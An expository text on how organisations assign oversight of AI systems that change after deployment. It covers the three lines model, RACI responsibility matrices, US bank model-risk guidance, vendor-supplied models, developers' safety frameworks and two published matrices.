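# Organisational oversight of AI systems that change after deployment

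## The three lines model, responsibility matrices and systems that change

Within an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system, oversight means checking that the system does what people want and stepping in when it does not. Somebody needs authority for this, meaning the recognised right to approve, change, restrict or stop the system. Organisations usually share out the work using two tools that did not originate with AI. The three lines model divides risk management between the people who run an activity, specialists who support and challenge them, and internal auditors. A responsibility matrix is a table that shows who does each task, who answers for it, and whom they must consult or inform.

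Managers normally fill in both the three lines model and the responsibility matrix before a system goes live. This suits a system that stays the same, but many AI systems change. Their developers (the organisations that build or train them) keep revising them. Their deployers (the organisations that use them in their own work) connect them to new data and use them for new tasks. The world in which the systems operate also changes.

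### The three lines model

The model's origins are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and says it probably appeared in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, suggested something similar in 1999. By 2003 the UK's financial regulator had noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the risk-software company Protecht. Two European associations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, published a diagram of the model in 2010. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, above all among banks.

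Most practitioners learned the version of the model in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association. The IIA was worried that large organisations had accumulated risk managers, compliance officers, quality inspectors and fraud investigators without settling how their jobs fitted together. In the worst cases, these people spent their time debating whose task was whose.

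In the IIA's model, the first line is operational managers. They own the risks of the activity they run, operate the controls day to day and repair them when they fail. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) explain in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* that these staff know the workflow, so they can notice a weakness early and tell the right manager at once. The second line is functions such as risk management and compliance, which management sets up to help build the first line's controls and to monitor them. Arndorfer and Minto add that in banks it also includes model validation, the checking of the mathematical models a bank relies on. The third line is internal audit. Its staff examine whether the whole arrangement works, including how well the other two lines perform, and give the board an independent judgement, which auditors call assurance.

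In the IIA's 2013 model, the board and senior management stood outside the three lines, which served them. Second-line functions reported mainly to management, though in some industries a compliance function also reported directly to the board. Internal audit reported to the board. The IIA explained that this difference matters because second-line staff may intervene and redesign a control themselves, so they "cannot offer truly independent analyses" of it to the board.

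In July 2020 the IIA dropped the word "defense" from the model's name because, its announcement explained, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection (IIA, 2020). The new diagram, in a paper published that month, has four actors: the governing body (usually a board), management, internal audit, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. Management now contains both the first and the second line, so senior managers no longer sit in a separate box above them. The board delegates tasks and resources to management and decides how much risk the organisation will accept. Management reports back on results and on risk. Internal audit reports separately to the board and only coordinates with management; neither commands the other.

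Several arrangements protect that separate line. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan, and can meet the auditors without management present. Auditors do not make management's decisions. If they have recently run an activity, they decline to give assurance on it, and a qualified outsider has to do so. The second line has weaker protection. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and some regulators require this, but the IIA considers second-line roles part of management regardless of reporting line.

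According to footnotes in the 2020 paper, the lines are roles, not departments, so one team or even one person can hold both first-line and second-line roles. The roles also all operate at the same time, not in numerical order. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, takes the same view and urges boards to design the lines as activities. As an example of how far practice can vary, it describes Unilever, which counts its local audit teams as the third line and has a corporate audit team as a fourth. FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, warns in its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) that in-between lines, with labels such as "1.5" or "1B", can dilute or fragment responsibility.

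The current text dates from 8 July 2026, when the IIA replaced its position paper with a formal statement by its global board. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, the statement is addressed chiefly to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the core structure intact, with more on accountability, independence and coordination. Protecht also sees no material change from 2020, so someone who learned that version can keep using it.

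### The responsibility matrix

Organisations use the three lines model to divide kinds of risk work among their parts, but it doesn't specify who approves a particular software update. For that, they borrow the responsibility matrix from project management, usually called RACI. The *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (NMSU, 2026), from New Mexico State University's IT project office, gives the usual definitions. The Responsible person completes the work, and the Accountable person is "ultimately answerable for the result and decision". Consulted people give input before anyone acts or decides. Informed people receive updates but neither approve nor perform the work. The Project Management Institute (PMI, 2026) applies the four roles to every task or decision, so each one gets its own row in the matrix.

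Take an invented insurer with an AI assistant that reads incoming claims, flags suspicious ones and drafts replies to customers. One row of its matrix might be "approve a new version of the fraud flag":

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new version of the fraud flag | Data scientist who runs the tests | Head of claims | Privacy lawyer | Claims handlers |

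The method's best-known rule is that each task has exactly one Accountable person, although several people may share the work and so be Responsible. TechTarget's *RACI matrix for project management success, with example* gives the rule in this strict form, which is the common one, while the NMSU guide says that a task should "usually" have one Accountable role. The reason for the rule is that if the head of claims and the head of technology both answer for the fraud flag, each can assume that the other has looked at the test results. Critics of the three lines model have a similar fear about its many layers. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

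The rule covers only the number of names in a cell, so a matrix can satisfy it even if the person named cannot understand a test report or has no power to switch the system off. The four letters also do not show which line a person belongs to. In the insurer's row, the data scientist and the head of claims both work in the first line, and the only challenge from outside that line comes from a lawyer whom they must consult but whose advice they need not follow.

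### How a deployed system changes

A post-deployment change is any alteration after release to the model, its instructions, memory, tools, permissions or surroundings that can affect what the system does. The definition is broad because the system's behaviour depends on more than the model itself (the trained program that turns inputs into outputs). The insurer's assistant could undergo all six common kinds of change in a single year.

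| Kind of change | How it comes about | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the owner | The organisation trains its own model again on newer data | The data team retrains the fraud flag on last year's claims |
| A vendor's update | An outside supplier replaces or adjusts a component | The supplier of the language model that drafts replies switches to a newer version |
| Learning from live feedback | The system adjusts its own model from results as they arrive | Each night the fraud flag shifts towards the cases that investigators chose to pursue that day |
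| Accumulated memory | The system stores notes and reads them again later | A note about a customer's complaint in March colours a reply in September |
| New tools or permissions | Someone connects the system to more software or lets it do more | The assistant, which used to draft replies, may now pay small claims by itself |
| Drift | The incoming data or the world changes while the model stays the same | Fraudsters start to submit AI-generated photographs of damage, which the flag has never met |

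When a system learns from feedback, the numbers inside its model change, so in principle an engineer can find the difference by comparing today's model with last month's. Memory can look the same from outside, but it changes only what the model reads before it answers. The same comparison would find nothing, even though the assistant now writes to a customer in a different tone. New permissions can also leave the model unchanged while making its mistakes more serious. If an assistant that used to write drafts for human review can now make payments, a wrong payment will have left the account before anyone sees it.

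Who decides on a change also matters. Retraining, new permissions and edits to the assistant's written instructions start with a choice inside the insurer, so someone could ask for approval first. A vendor's update starts with a choice in another company, and the insurer may hear of it in advance, afterwards or not at all. With live feedback and memory, somebody at the insurer decided once to let the system learn or remember, and every later change follows without a further decision. Drift happens without any decision about the system. One kind of change can also lead to another, as when a team notices drift and retrains the model to correct it, which happens often.

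### Authority fixed in advance

When an organisation completes its three lines and responsibility matrix before launch and then leaves them in place, authority over the system is fixed in advance. Who holds that authority, and within what limits, changes only by formal revision. Relying on this arrangement means relying on three claims that people tend to treat as one.

An organisation that says it oversees an AI system is making three claims. The first is that it has named people who know enough to judge the system and have the power to act on what they find. The second is that the system now running is the one those people approved. The third is that reviews happen often enough to catch a change before it does much damage.

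Any of the three claims can be false while the others are true. If the insurer's head of claims is well chosen and a review is due next month, but the vendor switched language models last week, only the claim about the system is false. If the assistant hasn't changed but the head of claims has left and her successor has never seen a test report, the claim about people is false. And if the head of claims is well chosen and the software is still the version she approved, a new kind of fraud can still spread for ten months between yearly reviews.

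That last case shows that the claim about the system is ambiguous. "The same thing" can mean the same software version, which anyone can check by comparing version numbers. It can also mean that everything the approval relied on is unchanged, including the memory, the permissions and the kinds of claims customers send in. After drift, the system is still the same in the first sense but not in the second, and accumulated memory can have the same effect. An organisation has to decide which sense its approvals use, because a version check tests only the first.

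The claim about people has the strongest support in the frameworks. The IIA recommended in 2013 that every line have suitable policies and role definitions, and some regulators have turned the idea into a duty. The Central Bank of the UAE, for instance, requires a bank's senior management to "clearly assign authority, responsibility and reporting relationships". Naming people is also the whole purpose of a responsibility matrix. In 2020 the IIA partly addressed whether they are the right people by calling for expertise in the second line and for competence and independence in internal audit. There is much less support for the words "in advance". Neither of those IIA papers treats a product's launch as the deadline for assigning roles, and the PMI advises project managers to revisit their plan for involving people as the project progresses.

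The assumption that an approved system stays as approved comes from how people use these frameworks. The IIA's papers deal with an organisation's objectives and risks, not with versions of a product, and they assume that risks change. In 2013, the second line's possible duties included identifying emerging issues and alerting managers to changing risk scenarios. The Basel Committee's 2015 principles, which Arndorfer and Minto quote, call for a bank's controls to "keep pace with changes to the bank's risk profile". The habit more likely began in project work, where the matrix was first used. A project ends when the team hands over what it has made, and a bridge mostly stays as it was when the engineer approved it. When a team fills in the row "approve the model" and closes the project, the original approval continues to be applied to whatever version is running now.

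The frameworks support review without saying how often. The IIA counts monitoring and review as parts of any risk-based decision and expects the first line to keep up a "continuous dialogue" with the board. FMSB wants the lines to develop and review their mandates together. Neither sets an interval, so a yearly review is the organisation's own choice, even where staff assume it is part of the model. Some users of the model want to keep that freedom. In its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), written on behalf of corporate secretaries and general counsel, the Society for Corporate Governance asks the IIA to present the model as a conceptual framework and not as a governance standard or an auditing checklist. A compulsory review interval would be hard to reconcile with that request. Whoever sets the interval for an AI system therefore has to base it on how fast that system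 changes.

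## Assigning the three lines for an AI system

Because the three lines are roles and not departments, an organisation chart won't show who belongs in each. Starting from a single system works better, by asking who can change what it does, who can challenge those people effectively, and who tells the board whether the challenge works. The answers depend largely on who controls the model. A bank that builds its own credit model decides on every new version. A company that rents a language model decides how to use it, but the vendor decides when to change it. An AI developer controls the model but sees only part of how its customers use it.

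### A bank that builds its own model

The three lines are most firmly established in banking. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said they had implemented the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has standards for certain large banks that give separate roles to "front line units", "independent risk management" and internal audit (OCC, 2023).

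Take an invented bank whose data scientists have built a statistical model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. A sensible assignment would look like this:

| Line | Who | Before release | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Head of consumer lending, with the data scientists who built the model | State what the model is for, test it, write down its limits | Report the change, test again, correct or rebuild the model if it has got worse |
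| Second | Model validation team, compliance | Examine the design and the test results, demand corrections, set limits on use | Decide how much to re-examine, challenge the first line's account of the change |
| Third | Internal audit | Check that validation is rigorous, without approving the model | Pick past changes and check that people followed the bank's policy |

The head of lending is in the first line with the data scientists because she decides how many loans depend on the model's score. A mediocre model used for one small product can matter less than a good one used to decide every mortgage.

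Until April 2026 the main American text on this work was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a booklet from its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

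SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against a bank that breaks the law or falls into unsafe practices through poor management of its models.

The principle closest to the three lines model is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. The experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model altered. If a bank's head of lending is free to ignore the validators' reports, the bank does not have effective challenge, even if the validators are expert and independent.

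That challenge happens mainly during validation. For the loan model, the validators would first examine its conceptual soundness, asking why the data scientists chose these data and assumptions and how well they tested the result. Later they would compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. Where an urgent business need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest telling the people involved about the model's limits and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A model can therefore go live before the second line has finished validating it, and someone has to keep track of the conditions on its use.

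Monitoring continues after release to check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change, so it covers drift as well as deliberate alterations. If performance has slipped, the bank may adjust the model, rebuild it, or add an overlay, a correction that staff apply to the model's output. SR 26-2 also covers new uses of an unchanged model. If the bank starts to use its loan score to set credit card limits, sound practice is to analyse the new use and review the existing controls.

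The agencies ask banks to name the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development through validation to monitoring, and to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff carry out its policies, but generally doesn't repeat the validation. The agencies describe this role only for banks where audit takes part in managing model risk.

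The new guidance is less strict than the old about where validators sit in the organisation. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site that draws on an analysis by the law firm Orrick, reports that the guidance no longer includes fixed annual reviews for all models, prescribed reporting lines for validators, or a checklist of tasks for internal audit. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could now put validators and developers under the same manager without departing from the text, provided the validators stay objective and can still get things changed. This makes independence harder to judge from outside. To find out whether validators have influence, an inspector has to look at what they did, such as the models they sent back and the limits they imposed, and not just at reporting lines on a chart.

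SR 26-2 gives no timetable for validating later changes. How often and how thoroughly a bank validates a model depends on several factors, including the frequency and scope of changes to it. The bank has to specify in its own policy whether a retrained loan model goes back to the validators, and who decides.

### Generative and agentic AI at the bank

SR 26-2 covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI takes actions by itself, usually through other software. The agencies excluded both in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and said that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to resolve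 many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, themselves.

The invented bank's loan model falls within SR 26-2, but the bank could easily also run an assistant outside the guidance that reads applicants' letters and drafts replies. If someone then connects the two, so that the assistant collects the documents, fetches the score and sends the decision, a lending system that was mostly inside the guidance is now partly outside it. The loan model has not changed, and the validators may never hear of the connection. The bank can avoid this by assigning the three lines to the whole lending system rather than to each model in its inventory.

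In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information (a public call for comments) on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December 2026, contains no such request. It lists only the OCC's bulletins, so the Federal Reserve or the FDIC could have published one separately.

In *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC issued a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners who look at how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, taken from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) notes in the framework that the text applies more to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 deals with the rest. It intends to update the framework regularly.

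The OCC suggests that a bank classify systems by what happens if they fail, how much power they have to act, and how closely people watch them, more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 excludes simple rule-following software, so a bank that gave second-line attention only to "models" as SR 26-2 defines them would miss the payment program, even though it may be the riskier system.

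The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how the roles might work under a framework that creates no new requirements for banks. The board and senior management may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use, keep a full inventory of systems, and give someone authority to approve a system at important points in its life. Before deployment and again after a material change, the bank may record what the system is for and what it may do, and reassess its risk. Internal reports may list accountable owners, significant changes and exceptions to controls. The framework's most useful feature for assigning the lines is that the owner's work starts again when the system changes materially.

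The OCC uses "assurance" broadly, to cover testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit. A test that the assistant's own developers ran is useful evidence, but it is first-line work and not independent. A bank that reports it to the board as assurance has skipped independent review.

Supervisors are asking questions even without binding rules. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. According to its unnamed sources, one question was whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank would probably struggle to answer that without being able to name who would step in.

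### A company that buys its model from a vendor

The insurer from the previous section rents the language model that drafts its replies to customers. Its first line is the head of claims, who owns the process, and the staff who write the assistant's instructions and connect it to the insurer's data. The second line is compliance, privacy, information security and risk management, and the third is internal audit. All of these people work for the insurer, and none of them can change the model or prevent the vendor from changing it.

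Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, argues that the lines still work if each moves closer to daily operations. She co-founded a vendor, KLA Digital, and supports her opinion with no cases or data, but her division of the work is unusually specific. Before release, the first line decides whether the system drafts, recommends or acts, which inputs are off limits, which outputs need a person's approval, and when staff should pause it. It also decides who will judge, after a major vendor update, whether the process still fits the risk the company agreed to accept. In her view, the business team can't hand this accountability to the vendor or to a data science team.

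The second line turns general principles into numbers and triggers. At the insurer, compliance might say what share of drafted replies a person must read, how much drift calls for a review, and what evidence claims handlers must keep. Serine also makes the second line responsible for defining which changes to the model are material and which are ordinary maintenance. This is a good choice because a head of claims who wants to deploy a new version quickly has a reason to call it maintenance.

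She says auditors should pick real cases and follow each from the input to the action taken. They should find out who reviewed it, whether that person had enough context to disagree, and, if anyone overrode the system, why. She warns that the results of control tests done in January may no longer apply in April if the vendor has updated the system. An auditor who relies only on approval records would then be checking the earlier version.

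At a buyer, the three lines divide the work of handling a later change roughly as follows. When the vendor announces a new version, the owner in the first line has staff run it on old claims, compares the drafts with earlier ones, and proposes to keep, restrict or suspend the assistant. Compliance checks that proposal against the thresholds it set and can hold the change back. Audit later examines whether these steps were followed. If the vendor announces nothing, the process doesn't start, so someone in the first line also needs the job of looking for unannounced changes.

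SR 26-2 takes a similar position for banks on the models within its scope. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still regard it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance, have it validated by internal or outside experts, and keep monitoring whether it remains fit for purpose. American guidance on vendors in general may also change, as the OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk on 11 September 2026 and extended the comment period on 13 November.

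The vendor's own staff are awkward to place. They do work that would be first-line work if the insurer employed them, since they build the model and repair it. But they don't answer to the head of claims, and they serve many customers whose interests differ from the insurer's. Nor can they act as the outside assurance providers in the IIA's diagram, because they would be judging their own product. It helps to place outsiders by the work they do and by whose direction they follow:

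| Outsider's work | Where it belongs | Who answers for it at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers update the model for all customers | Outside the three lines | Head of claims, for continuing to use the model |
| Vendor's engineers adjust the insurer's own installation, on its instructions | First line | Head of claims |
| A consultant with no stake in the product validates it | Second line | Chief risk officer |
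| An audit firm examines controls for the insurer's auditors | Third line | Head of internal audit |

The top row matters most for a changing system. The insurer can't direct the update and has authority only over its own use of the assistant. It can test the assistant, restrict its use, switch supplier or stop using it. This authority is only useful if the head of claims can suspend the assistant without the vendor's agreement and her staff can answer customers without it for a while.

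A vendor may have three lines of its own and may share its test results or an auditor's report. The insurer's second line should read these, but they cover the vendor's controls and what the vendor considers normal use. The insurer can't learn from them whether its own claims handlers have stopped reading the drafts. SR 26-2 recommends proper oversight and clearly defined roles for outside experts whom a bank hires to help manage model risk. The same advice suits the lower three rows of the table.

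Small companies often have no internal auditors. An outside firm can do the work, but Schuett notes that external audits typically cover a single point in time and that outsiders may lack context. Both weaknesses get worse when the vendor updates its model every few weeks. A small buyer could reduce them by asking for several short checks a year, each after a major update, instead of one long annual visit.

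### An AI developer

Schuett's 2022 proposal is still the most detailed for the companies that build the most advanced systems. He had in mind large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, and what were then smaller research laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

Schuett's first line is research and product development. In a large company, the manager of an individual AI product has the lowest level of responsibility. In a laboratory, it is the senior researcher who leads a project. Above them are middle managers and then an executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's responsibility between two people, for the same reason that a responsibility matrix names one Accountable person. The first line identifies and estimates risks, for instance by studying past incidents or rehearsing scenarios. It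 also reduces those risks, for instance by training the model further on selected data or limiting who can use it, and keeps the board informed.

The second line combines risk management with legal and compliance staff, and a chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process. Schuett places the legal team in the first line if it is responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if it only advises and has no power to decide. The same test is useful for other specialists.

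That test fits badly with effective challenge, which requires enough standing to get things changed. An organisation can satisfy both if it separates the power to block a release from the power to design and ship a fix. A safety reviewer who blocks a release until someone fixes a fault is still challenging other people's work. Once she designs the fix and decides to ship it, she is doing first-line work, and another person has to review it. This happens easily after release, because the specialist who finds a fault in a running system is often the person best able to repair it.

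In Schuett's third line, internal auditors can check whether the company complies with its rules, or search more broadly for new risks. Before or after release, they can also bring in a red team, a group that deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find its weaknesses. An ethics board could share this role if it is independent of management. Schuett thought that large technology companies needed to "bring AI to internal audit" because their auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Research laboratories usually had no auditors.

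The proposal assigns duties by role, not by stage of a product's life, so applying it to updates takes some inference. A research lead who retrains a released model is in the first line again and must do the same risk assessment as before. The risk team should hear of the change early enough to object, and the auditors should also examine decisions about updates. A developer that applied the three lines only to newly named models would miss many of the changes its customers experience.

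In 2022, Schuett found no mention of the three lines model in the big technology companies' filings to the US securities regulator or in the other publications he examined. Public information suggested that the smaller laboratories hadn't adopted it either. He noted some similarities to the model, including that the big companies all seemed to have internal audit. These findings are based on what companies published, and whether a company uses the model's name doesn't reliably show whether it divides the work that way.

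By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company tests for severe risks and who decides what to do about them. None of these frameworks follows the three lines exactly.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group resembles a second line that can object but can't block. A model goes back to the same people if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or if a change in how OpenAI offers the model means the earlier reports no longer apply. Smaller updates don't have to go back to them.

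The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to go ahead. If they did, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside party was to review whether the company had followed its own procedures. That review comes closest to a third line. The officer's role is mixed, because the same person managed the policy and helped make decisions under it. A full new assessment was required after a large increase in computing power or six months of accumulated improvements, so a single modest update wouldn't necessarily trigger one.

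Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate committees such as the company's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council were responsible for approving the response plan when a model reached a warning threshold. A committee makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a release through, but also makes it harder to say afterwards who is accountable for it.

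Developers rewrite these frameworks often, so the 2025 versions don't establish who approves a release at the end of 2026. Anyone judging a developer should read the version in force on the day of the release or update in question.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes much closer to the three lines. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns the most capable models, those that could cause harm on a large scale, and divides responsibility into four parts:

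| Responsibility in the code | Nearest equivalent | Example of a holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board, above the lines | Risk committee or audit committee |
| Ownership | First line | Head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Third line | Head of internal audit |

The code clearly resembles Schuett's proposal. It also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient, in which the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. American bank regulators, by contrast, have dropped prescribed reporting lines for validators. The European approach is easier for outsiders to check, while the American one better suits a small organisation where the only person able to understand the model works alongside its developers. However, a separate executive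 gives little protection if she learns about updates after their release.

### A separate AI risk team or an existing one

Each of these organisations has to decide whether to create a new team as its second line for AI. Schuett thinks a new team is less desirable at large technology companies because it could scatter responsibility, and he would rather expand the existing risk team's duties. For laboratories without a risk team, he accepts either a new team or extra duties for people elsewhere. The OCC takes a similar approach to banks. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on AI risk, reasoning that AI mostly adds to risks they already manage, such as credit and compliance.

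The case for a separate team rests on competence. Schuett observes that existing risk teams at technology companies mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation. Arndorfer and Minto, whose work on banks he summarises, list second-line staff's frequent lack of skill to challenge the first line as one of the three lines model's past failures. A compliance officer who can't read a test report will tend to accept the data scientist's summary of it, and she'll have to do so every month if the system changes monthly.

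Creating a new team may also lead people elsewhere to stop checking. If the insurer creates an AI risk team, the privacy lawyers may assume that it checks what the assistant remembers about customers, while the AI team assumes that the lawyers do, so nobody checks it. A team set up to promote AI within the company as well as to control it also has a reason to be lenient.

Most organisations would probably do better with a small group of AI specialists inside the existing second line, under the same chief risk officer as everyone else. The specialists can read the test reports, while the privacy lawyers remain responsible for privacy. For internal audit, Schuett likewise prefers a sub-team, or a few auditors with AI duties, to a separate AI audit department. A laboratory without a second line must build one, and may be tempted to use its technical safety researchers. Schuett generally advises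 against this, noting that such teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. They may also have built the safeguards under review. A company where nobody else understands the model may have to use them anyway, but it should at least ensure that no researcher reviews her own work, including the repairs she makes after release.

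## Writing a responsibility matrix and checking it for gaps

A responsibility matrix can settle who may approve an update only if it has a row for updates. The worst gaps are often rows that nobody thought to include, and a team can find many of them by reviewing the matrix before the system fails.

### Building the matrix

*Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, an undated guide by Smith and Erwin, describes five steps: choose a work process, list its decisions and activities, list the roles involved, assign the letters, and ask everyone on the chart for corrections.

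The choice of rows matters most. Rows based on the organisation chart, such as "IT supports the AI system", don't help anyone decide who approves a new version. Smith and Erwin want each row to begin with an action verb such as "approve" or "inspect", and they reject vague entries such as "attend meetings". For an AI system, the matrix also needs rows for events, such as a vendor's update or a jump in complaints. These can happen without anyone at the company choosing them, so somebody has to be responsible for noticing them as well as for responding.

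*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists nine things that need an owner: model design, data stewardship, validation, deployment approval, runtime operation, independent audit, incident response, redress for users, and notification of regulators. The list is a useful starting point, but it works better as a check for missing topics than as a set of finished rows. For example, "runtime operation" is too broad for a single row because it could include retraining, a new permission and an emergency stop, which may need different people.

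Smith and Erwin suggest 10 to 25 activities per chart. They also advise against charting a process that will soon change. This advice still allows charts for AI systems, because the process to chart is the company's way of handling changes, which can stay the same while the system changes. For example, the steps for approving a retrained model can be identical in March and September even if the two models are very different.

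Smith and Erwin recommend labelling the columns with roles rather than personal names, so that the chart stays valid even if new people fill every role. The roles can include suppliers and customers. The team then assigns the Responsible roles first, then the Accountable one, and finally the Consulted and Informed roles. Accountability in this guide includes the power to say yes or no. Smith and Erwin also advise limiting the number of Consulted roles, since each one adds a conversation that must happen before anyone can act.

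Engel and Duske (2025), in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, developed a matrix of core AI governance activities from a literature review and interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinational organisations. They looked at both the organisation as a whole and individual AI systems. They concluded that effective governance combines central accountability, held by the chief executive and other C-level executives, with responsibility spread among specialised AI roles. This differs from the view that accountability should sit at the lowest feasible level of the organisation. Nine interviews can show how large companies divide this work, or think they should, but not whether companies that divide it this way have fewer failures.

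The two recommendations are compatible if the matrix has rows at both levels. An executive can answer for the company's policy on changes to AI systems, while the manager who runs a particular system answers for each change to it. If an executive had to approve every retrained model at a company with hundreds of them, they would soon approve models without reviewing them.

A "C-level" entry also has to refer to one specific post. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of corporate leaders by the advisory firm Pearl Meyer, in which 32% said the top executives as a group were accountable for AI strategy. Another 27% named individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top executives, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. If a company writes "executive team" in the Accountable column, that single entry makes several people accountable.

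### Two published matrices

*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a system that lets bank staff and customers question and adjust an automated loan model in ordinary language. Its responsibility matrix has eight activities and seven columns, one of them for the HADA software. For an individual loan decision, the software is Responsible, the loan department's business manager is Accountable, and the customer is Consulted.

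Marking software as Responsible accurately records what does the work. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) likewise allows an organisation to record a software agent as the executor of a task. However, a person or an institutional role with the formal authority to do so must still accept the remaining risk. Because software is marked Responsible in the loan row, no employee has to look at a decision before the customer receives it. The manager answers for thousands of decisions she hasn't seen, so she needs a way to inspect some of them and to stop the rest.

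HADA doesn't clearly give the business manager the power to read the full record of an individual decision or to stop the model. In its list of each role's main privileges, she can set targets, approve or reject versions of the model, and view performance dashboards. The audit manager can read the full record, but that role has no letter in the loan-decision row. No role is listed as able to stop the model.

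Another row, on creating work tickets, lists the software as both Responsible and Accountable. The stakes are low, but "accountable" loses most of its usual meaning here. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews research on accountability among people and describes three phases. Someone gives an account of what they did, the other party questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. Cranefield and Oren think software agents could learn to take part in such exchanges, but present this as a research programme. If tickets go missing at a bank today, a log may help explain why, but a manager still has to answer for having relied on the software.

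The scripted demonstration of HADA shows how a matrix can let a bad change through. The business manager asks for a model that reduces credit losses. A data scientist adds the applicant's ZIP code (the US postal code), which improves the results, and asks the software to stress this gain to speed up approval. The manager approves the new version because she wants to act fast. The ethics manager has the ZIP code removed only after a customer notices it in his paperwork and complains that it could disadvantage people from poorer neighbourhoods. In the matrix, the ethics manager is only Informed when a new version goes live, although the list of privileges gives that role the power to approve or reject changes to the data the model uses. The chief credit officer is also only Informed, despite having the final sign-off in the list. A team should therefore compare its finished matrix with job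 descriptions and system permissions, since staff may be following those instead.

The other matrix comes from the book *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), which proposes AAM/5C, a model for large companies whose software agents act on their own within signed rules, called policies. The matrix covers 14 activities and ten roles. When a new policy goes into use, a Policy Engineer is Responsible and two people are Accountable: the Intent Architect, who sets the business goals and the limits of the agents' autonomy, and the Policy Auditor, who checks the policies and how they work in practice.

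Goujon deliberately breaks the rule of one Accountable person by requiring two people to sign changes to the agents' policy, so that one careless or dishonest employee can't widen the agents' powers alone. The usual objection still applies, because each person may rely on the other. Disagreement is less of a problem, since the old policy stays in force unless both sign. This is safe when the proposed change would give the agents more freedom but dangerous when it would correct a fault, so Goujon lets either person impose a restriction immediately and notify others afterwards.

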